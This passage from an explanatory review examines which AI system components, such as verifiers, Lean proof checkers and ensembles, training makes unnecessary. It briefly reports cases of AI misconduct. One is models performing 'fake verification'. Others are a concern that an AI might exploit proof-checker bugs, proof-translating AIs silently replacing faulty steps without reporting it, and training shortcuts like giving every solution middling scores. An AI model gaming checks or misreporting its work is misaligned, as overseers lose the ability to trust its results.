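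The harness also records submissions and prompts the agent to continue if it stops early. A separate program ends any command that is about to use up the machine's memory.

Memory management has become less important but has not disappeared. GLM 5.2 can take in a million tokens at once. When Brilliantov and colleagues limited it to about 64,000, the harness had to summarise earlier work an average of 9.5 times per run. On ten competitions, the medal rate was 57.5% with the full context window and 50.0% with the smaller one, a difference that could be due to chance.

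Shorter sessions may need more support. In sessions of up to six hours that produced a single solution, GLM 5.2 had a medal rate of 36.8%. The rate rose to 41.8% when the researchers added the time and job tools, reminders, model search, helpers and strict rules for testing solutions together. Hardly any of these additions made a significant difference alone.

Medal rates can show whether a clock or a strategy guide helps an agent, but not whether the agent still needs a list of allowed commands. The list is meant to limit what the agent can do to the machine, and an agent without it might win as many medals or more.

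## Which verifiers still add something to strong models?

An agent that makes several attempts at a task has to choose which one to submit. In the Kaggle experiments, teams of agents that exchanged messages sometimes produced a medal-winning submission but chose a different one, a mistake that a perfect verifier would have prevented.

Exact verifiers apply fixed rules. For example, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and the rules of chess determine who has won. An exact verifier can still be incomplete, since a unit test covers only the inputs its writer thought of. Learned verifiers are networks that estimate whether an answer is right. A reward model outputs a score, while a language model acting as a judge usually writes out its reasoning and then a verdict.

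### Rejection sampling and verifier gain

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers for school mathematics problems. They had a language model write many solutions, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a network to predict the label. This kind of network is called an outcome verifier because it scores the finished solution rather than each step.

A system can use a verifier to rank a batch of answers and keep the best. In rejection sampling, it generates answers one at a time until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure how much this helps by the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct:

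gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a

Here a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong ones, which is 12, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. That is 82%, a gain of about 22 percentage points. If it instead accepts 80% of the wrong ones, which is 32, then only 54 of the 86 accepted answers are right, and the gain falls to about 3 points.

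The verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Lu and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with actual rejection sampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs. The predictions matched better with ten attempts per problem than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts. The formula also pools all problems together, although on a problem the solver never gets right, more attempts only give a wrong answer more chances to pass.

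### Do models benefit from checking their own answers?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, three sets of academic questions, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing and judged the answer correct or incorrect. They compared three pairings:

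- Self-verification: a model checks its own answers.
- Verification within a family: a model checks answers from other models in its family, such as a large Llama 3 model checking a small one.
- Verification across families: a model checks answers from models in other families.

The strongest reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, more from verification within the same family, and most from verification across families. Better solvers were more useful for checking other families' answers, but not for checking their own. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers when checking themselves or closely related models. Even across families, a verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the solver's.

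Reasoning training widened the difference. It greatly improved the Qwen3 models' answers and made them better at checking answers from other model families, but it reduced how much they gained from checking their own.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, training has absorbed the separate self-check.

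However, a phrase count doesn't show that the checks work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that found most of this behaviour to be "fake verification", in which the model appears to re-examine its reasoning but the step has little effect on the answer. The small gain could then mean the model is bad at finding its own mistakes, both while solving and afterwards.

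Differences in solver strength also confound the comparison between pairings. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, which makes fewer mistakes. If the solver is right 90% of the time, no verifier can gain more than 0.10. When the same model checks models from other families, many of the solvers are weaker, so there are more mistakes to correct.

Strong solvers' mistakes are also harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 12 benchmarks. As solvers improved, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers. Filtering with GPT-4o closed 75.7% of the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. With strong solvers, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a 7-billion-parameter verifier, and neither helped much.

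A cleaner test of self-verification would have one model's answers checked by that model and by an equally strong model from another family. The results on similarity suggest that family itself matters, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference it explains.

Both studies used models that are now old. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides some newer evidence that different models make different mistakes. It used Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking to select among another model's answers, and found that their agreement was still a useful sign of correctness.

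A model may also gain more from checking itself on long tasks, where the check can bring in new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. Comparing several attempts can reveal disagreements between them. The checker can also focus entirely on one doubtful claim, look up a source, repeat a calculation, or use a checklist based on earlier failures. The verifiers in Lu and colleagues' tests had only the problem and the proposed answer, so their results provide little evidence about checkers with tools.

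### Training models to check

Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check solutions, and whether the reverse is true. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps in two ways. They rewarded one version of each model for solving mathematics problems correctly. The other version also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for judging correctly whether they were right. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing each solution with a reference answer. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions so that the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

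The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy in judging solutions written by another model.

| Parameters | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
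| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to check solutions improved their problem solving about as much as training them to solve problems directly. The 7-billion-parameter model also used about 1,150 tokens per solution instead of 4,460, perhaps because it spent fewer tokens on ineffective checks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at checking almost as much when it learned to solve as when it learned to check. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the asymmetry disappears in larger models.

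This experiment uses the exact verifier, a program that compares answers with reference answers, only during training. The model learns from its verdicts to estimate whether an answer is correct when no reference answer is available, but these estimates can be wrong.

### Facts that models recognise but cannot recall

A self-check can help only if a model is better at judging an answer than at producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of this generation-verification gap. In computational cases, such as Sudoku, finding a solution takes much more work than checking it. In aesthetic cases, a model can prefer writing that is better than any it can produce. In factual cases, it can recognise an answer it cannot recall.

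The researchers studied the factual gap by training eight small models on 150 invented facts. One was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure, then asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure and whether a wrong candidate was. The models learned to judge candidates before they could name the cure, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to name the cure collapsed, while the ability to judge candidates declined more slowly.

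GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. For facts with very little coverage, such as old lottery numbers, they could neither recall the answer nor judge whether a given answer was correct. With somewhat more coverage they could judge but not recall, and with enough they could do both. The gap between judging and recalling is therefore most useful for facts with enough coverage for a model to judge, but not enough for it to recall.

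Even there, it may not improve the model's own answers much. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models could reject wrong answers that someone else supplied, whereas in a self-check the model has to reject the answer it found most plausible. This may be why Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on factual questions than on mathematics and logic. Models can also fail to reject outdated answers when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models gave it when asked, but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

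Scientific tasks can have similar gaps. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a DNA sequence-reading task that models could almost never solve, although several could tell valid solutions from invalid ones.

### How a proof checker works

Exact verifiers avoid the problem of shared mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. This makes f zero in the formula for verifier gain, so every accepted proof is valid, however weak the solver.

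A verifier's false positives matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. A learned verifier that accepts 90% of valid proofs and 30% of invalid ones would accept about 333 invalid proofs for every valid one. A proof checker would accept only the valid one, which makes it worthwhile to run the 1,000 attempts.

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user writes a precise statement and then a proof of it. Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals some number added to itself:

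1. The assumptions provide numbers j and k such that a = j + j and b = k + k.
2. The proof must supply a number r such that a + b = r + r. It supplies j + k.
3. It then cites laws of addition to show that (j + j) + (k + k) = (j + k) + (j + k).

Lean checks that each law applies exactly as the proof uses it. If the proof had supplied j + k + 1, no valid steps could have completed it.

Most of Lean helps people write proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that only a small part, the kernel, decides whether to accept them. As long as the kernel works, a mistake in the rest of the software, or in the AI that wrote the proof, can't make a false theorem pass. The kernel might have bugs, so careful users also run independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share them.

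In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a proof, although Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Lean's developers responded with more and better checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced that Lean includes four additional kernels, among them con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. A version in Rust guards against faults in the compiler. The checker has persisted in this case, and AI helped improve it.

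### From contest proofs to research proofs

A proof checker can provide rewards in training, much as an answer checker did for DeepSeek-R1. Unlike an answer checker, it needs no reference answer, and it checks every step, so a model can't earn a reward by reaching the right result with bad reasoning. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 it helped reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean.

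A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on contest problems with proofs in ordinary prose, which people graded. They didn't need formal proofs, so it would have been reasonable to guess that stronger models were absorbing the proof checker.

By late 2026, formal proofs had become common again, this time for research. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which means that some polynomials cannot be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that the 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

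New research can take far longer to check than contest proofs, which are short and graded by people who already know how to solve the problems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995. Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

The formal check can also catch real mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that three of the papers contained a sign error and that OpenAI has retracted them. None of the three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to compare error rates, but a sign error is the kind of mistake a proof checker would catch.

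A removal test that counts only solved problems would not measure this benefit. A model might find just as many correct proofs without Lean, but its users would have to work out which ones are correct.

### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also replace some software testing. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing, which means finding bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

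OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements and proved them in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs run to about 180 million lines and establish that the test programs have no memory errors on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, which can be over 500 million bits long. During the proof work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

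The proofs cover only the libraries as compiled for RISC-V processors, and only the ways the test programs use them. They also don't establish that a library gives the right results, since a program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer. For the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm, Claude proved the stronger claim that it follows the published specification.

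### What a proof checker cannot check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. The code lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because setting all three to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

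A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six small files that appear to prove something absurd, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Automatic checks exposed three of them, which relied on added assumptions or avoided the kernel. The other three used misleading definitions, and every kernel accepted them. For example, if someone redefines the plus sign, "2 + 2 = 5" can be true of the new operation, and only a reader who looks up the definition will notice.

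Honest authors can also publish Lean code that proves less than their text claims. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind that site's own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Xena estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code don't formally state their main theorem. One paper settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

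Checking what a formally proved theorem states can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, but a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem states. Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

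Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem in December 2026 shows why the definitions behind a formal statement matter. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has both lengths and angles, maps some smaller nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, which need only lengths, so a formal statement about Banach spaces would have repeated a known result. Go Check Yourself traced the definitions in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Three kernels also accepted the proof.

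Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change. The theorem is still true if its formal statement is faithful, but readers can't rely on the written argument to explain why.

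Comparing the formal and written versions still requires a person or a learned verifier. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve 3SAT problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic used other copies of the models that wrote its Lean proof to compare it with the written one. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of self-verification produced the smallest gains of the pairings they tested. A mathematician, or a model from another family, would be less likely to overlook the same mistakes.

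## Were ensembles absorbed, or did they return as parallel sampling?

Ensembles also help less when their members make the same mistakes. Ensembles of separately trained networks once won major machine learning contests, and engineers then found ways to get much of the same benefit from a single network. With language models, ensembles have returned as multiple answers sampled from the same model.

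### Why averaging needs different mistakes

Suppose five voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 84%

If five voters are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If five independent voters are each right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

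Real voters share some mistakes. Suppose 10% of the questions fool everyone and mistakes on the rest are independent, with each voter still right 70% of the time overall. Five voters then reach 83%, almost as high as with full independence. A thousand voters reach only 90%, because they all still miss the questions that fool everyone, while a thousand fully independent voters would practically always be right.

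### Netflix and ImageNet

In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Amatriain reports in *Big & Personal* that after a year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix put the two best algorithms into its product. They had typical errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 stars on their own, and a weighted average of the two had an error of 0.88.

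The final winners of the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*. Netflix tested some of the new methods in the winning blend and decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort.

Ensembles also did well in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets, gives the error rates of several systems. An error means the right label was not among the program's five best guesses.

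| System | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| VGG (2014 entry) | 8.43% | 7.32% |
| GoogLeNet (2014 entry) | 7.89% | 6.66% |
| PReLU-net | 5.71% | 4.94% |
| BN-Inception | 5.81% | 4.82% |
| ResNet (2015 winner) | 4.49% | 3.57% |

A single ResNet beat every earlier ensemble, yet combining six ResNets cut the error by about another 20%, compared with 16% for GoogLeNet's ensemble. The percentages are rough, because the ensembles differed in size and most of the single networks were scored on different photographs. Still, the table shows no sign that the gain was disappearing. The main drawback was the extra computation, since an ensemble has to run every network on every photograph.

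### Fitting an ensemble into one network

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean reduced the computation needed to use an ensemble by training a single network to reproduce its probabilities (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015). These probabilities contain more information than the right label alone. Given an image of a BMW, an ensemble may assign "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, from which the single network can learn something about what the objects look like.

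To make the small probabilities count for more in training, they divided the network's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before converting them into probabilities:

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

If the BMW, the truck and the carrot had scores of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at a temperature of 1, and 52%, 29% and 19% at a temperature of 5.

They tested the method on a speech recognition network that identified the sound in each short stretch of a recording. One network was right 58.9% of the time, an average of ten 61.1%, and a single distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network kept 86% of the ensemble's gain and took a tenth of the computation to run. The ten networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting values. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*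 (2020) points out that older theories of ensembles do not explain why averaging such similar networks helps, or why distillation can pass the improvement on to a single network.

Dropout avoids training separate networks. It switches off a random half of a network's internal units for each training example, so each example trains a slightly different network, and all of these networks share parameters. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) presents this as an efficient form of model averaging. The finished network uses all its units at reduced strength and does about as well as an average over many of the networks with units switched off. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) reports that dropout lowered a standard network's error on handwritten digits from 1.6% to 1.3%. These results don't show how much of the gain from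 averaging separately trained networks is kept with dropout. ResNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2015, did not use dropout.

Another method averages the networks' parameters. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) started from one pretrained image network, CLIP, and trained 72 versions of it on ImageNet with different settings. It then added versions to the average one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on separate photographs did not fall. The best single version scored 80.38%, the averaged network 81.03%, and an ensemble chosen in the same way 81.90%. Averaging kept 43% of the ensemble's gain over the best single version, while needing no more computation to run than one network. On photographs unlike the training data, the averaged network did slightly better than the ensemble, scoring 50.75% against 49.44%. Averaging works because versions trained from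 the same starting point often stay close enough that the parameters between them also work well.

Developers of language models now average snapshots from a single training run. The base model of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is such an average, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six snapshots, taken 1.6 billion training tokens apart. However, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of the several averages its developers tried was better across the board than the snapshot they chose.

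Many current language models are mixtures of experts, which work differently from ensembles despite the name. A small gating network sends each token to a few experts, which are parts of the model's layers. The gate and the experts are trained together, and each expert specialises in the inputs it receives. No expert can answer a question by itself, so there are no independent answers to compare. The purpose is to run only part of a large model for each token, and a single run can still produce a wrong answer.

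### Voting among a model's own answers

Language models made ensembles easy to build, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. Best-of-N scores each of N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it also works for essays or programs, where answers rarely match exactly.

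Leading companies sell similar methods as premium modes. In 2025, Google described Gemini's Deep Think mode as exploring many ideas in parallel, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents on one question. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning mode set to "pro". That setting may not involve parallel sampling, since a model can also use extra computation to produce one longer chain of thought.

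Sampling several answers can still add a lot on hard tasks. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of long web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of the questions correctly with one attempt. Choosing the model's most confident answer from 16 attempts raised this to 24.6%. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 38.3% of the questions, so better selection could have added up to 13.7 points.

The gain per sample falls as the number of samples grows. In *OMIBench* (2026), which uses olympiad problems with several images, each doubling of the number of votes improved results by roughly the same amount, up to 16 votes. The gains must eventually level off, because adding votes only makes the result more likely to be the model's most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, a vote over a thousand samples will almost certainly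 pick the wrong one. Choosing varied attempts may not help either, since *HeavySkill* (2026) found that it did about as well as choosing at random.

To count as having persisted, parallel sampling should also beat one longer attempt with the same computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two in theory. In its example, one attempt fails 16% of the time, and thinking for much longer reduces this to 8%. Suppose all samples succeed or fail together in a share ρ of cases and are independent in the rest. A vote over very many samples then fails in 0.16 × ρ of cases, so it beats longer thinking only if ρ is below about 0.5.

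In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of different samples from the same model, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. At that correlation, longer thinking would give better results in the example. But real models do not always use extra time well. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts did better than a series in which the model saw its earlier solutions. One possible reason is that seeing earlier solutions makes the model less likely to explore new ones.

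### Training a model to compare its answers

A right answer is often among the samples, so researchers have tried to help models find it. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models judged their answers more accurately when comparing them in pairs than when scoring them one at a time. On one programming problem, a model scoring solutions separately gave 12 of 16 the maximum score of 10, although only four were correct.

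Their method runs a tournament. The model rates two solutions at a time from 1 to 10, and a program calculates each solution's share of wins, giving clear wins more weight:

score(i) = Σ w(i,j) v(i,j) / Σ w(i,j)

Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and w is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum. A solution that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 scores 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.11) = 0.86. After the first rounds, the program mostly pairs solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

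Gemini 2.5 Flash made eight attempts at each of 300 software bugs. Taking the first attempt fixed 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by separate scoring fixed 28.3%, and choosing by the tournament fixed 33.3%. In another test, the tournament raised a smaller model's accuracy on hard programming problems from 40.2% to 63.9%. On easy problems, the first attempt was right 99.3% of the time, so the tournament could add almost nothing. Parallel sampling therefore stops being useful on a task once a model masters it, though people may then move on to harder tasks.

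Singh and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write solutions and compare them at the same time. They rewarded only confident ratings, because otherwise the model gave every solution a middling score. The model could also start writing empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong, so they trained it only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

Training the model to both write and judge solutions improved its first answers on three programming tests by 2.7 to 8.7 points over training it only to write them. The model still did better with the tournament, and more comparisons improved the results further. Training had improved both the answers and the judge, but a program outside the model still had to collect the answers and organise the comparisons.

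### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

An ensemble of different models should make more varied errors than repeated samples from one model. In Chen's tests, errors from different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42, about half the correlation between samples from one model. Combining three answers from different models beat combining three from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

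Combining models of unequal quality usually worked less well than using the best one alone. Across all 455 groups of three from Chen's 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

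No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500. That figure may be too high, because the automatic grading may have rejected some correct answers. The best model scored only 83.6%, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in 2025. The question format also affects how often every model fails. With many models and only a few options, at least one is likely to guess right. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always chose the right option, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same ten questions.

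Correlation also reduces the value of a panel of judges. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters.

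The correlation between models' errors seems to be higher among better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as making the same mistake. The study also compared models of different quality at one time, which is weaker evidence than following the same test over successive generations of models.

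Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%.

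Among 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, measured by applying simple classifiers to the models' internal values. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose slightly with another type of classifier. The models judged fixed claims, so the benefit could be larger when one model checks another's answers.

### Ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

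Ensembles can also indicate when not to trust an answer. Suppose two networks each give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. Their matching predictions suggest that the photograph itself is ambiguous. If one network gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes mostly from what the networks have or haven't learned. More training data could resolve that disagreement, but not the ambiguity caused by the blur.

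Ordinary distillation loses this distinction because the student learns only the average of the ensemble's predictions (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, 2020). That paper and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trained the student to reproduce the spread of the predictions as well.

With language models, agreement between samples can replace agreement between networks. When Chen sampled five answers from the small model GPT-5-nano, correct results had more agreement than incorrect ones in about 90% of comparisons. Sending only the doubtful questions to a stronger model gave 11.4 points more accuracy than sending random questions at the same cost. In *LoHoSearch*, however, the model's confidence in individual answers was a better guide than voting.

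Gorbett and colleagues came closer to testing whether one model's uncertainty is as informative as several models'. They trained classifiers to find the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. A classifier that read the internal values of one model did as well as one that read both. This is evidence against the value of a second model for this task, but two models are a very small ensemble. The best classifiers ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% on new datasets.

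## Why can training absorb some components and not others?

A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first. However well a model learns to check itself, the answer and the check still come from the same source. Independence is one of five explanations for why a component helps, and they differ in what they imply about further training:

- The component made up for a weakness. A fixed tree search helped Gemma 4 beat more human entries in Kaggle competitions, while the stronger GLM 5.2 did better without one.
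- It supplies information that the model can't have, such as the terms of a private contract.
- It gives exactness or a guarantee. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, while a model that is right 99% of the time lets some through.
- It does more computation than one pass of the model can. The network that learned chess from Stockfish's scores and plays without search has a rating about 410 Elo below Stockfish's.
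- Its value lies in being independent of the model. Strong reasoning models gained little from checking their own answers and more from checking those of other model families.

### Weaknesses, information, guarantees and independence

The weakness explanation fits many of the components that disappeared. Object detectors, for example, stopped needing non-maximum suppression when their training changed. But this explanation is too easy to apply afterwards, because one can simply infer from a component's disappearance that it made up for a weakness, and from its survival that the weakness is still there.

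This explanation predicts something only if researchers name the weakness in advance and measure it. Tian and colleagues came close to doing this when they separately measured how often each of their trip-planning agents delivered a plan and how good its plans were.

Missing information is a firmer basis for predicting which components training can't absorb, but only when no one could have put the facts in the training data. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) tested an embodied agent, one that acts in an environment. It is a less clear case because training on the agent's earlier experience was possible but worked less well than retrieving records of it. With the same parameters, the agent succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts without retrieval and in 49 with it. Retrieval also did 23 points better than a version trained to carry such experience in its parameters.

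*T1* (2025) gives a small theorem about how much information a model must memorise to check whether a + b = c. If a and b can each take M values, there are about 2M³ combinations of a, b and c, or roughly two million when M is 100. Without a tool, the information needed grows at least in proportion to M³, and with a tool it is zero. This seems to describe a model that memorises sums, and a model that has learned column addition should need much less. That model could still make a mistake on a long sum, so better training reduces the need for a calculator but does not provide a calculator's guarantee of an exact answer.

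If independence matters, a checker's value should depend on how often it shares the model's mistakes. A stronger checker may therefore add little if its errors have become more like the model's. Researchers can measure this overlap before they build a system, as Chen did by calculating how strongly models' errors are correlated.

### Training a student on a harness's records

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested the computational explanation directly. The researchers used a small model in a harness as the teacher, then trained a student on records of what the teacher did. The student had the same size and design as the teacher's model but worked without the harness. If the harness only imposed good habits, the student should have been able to learn them.

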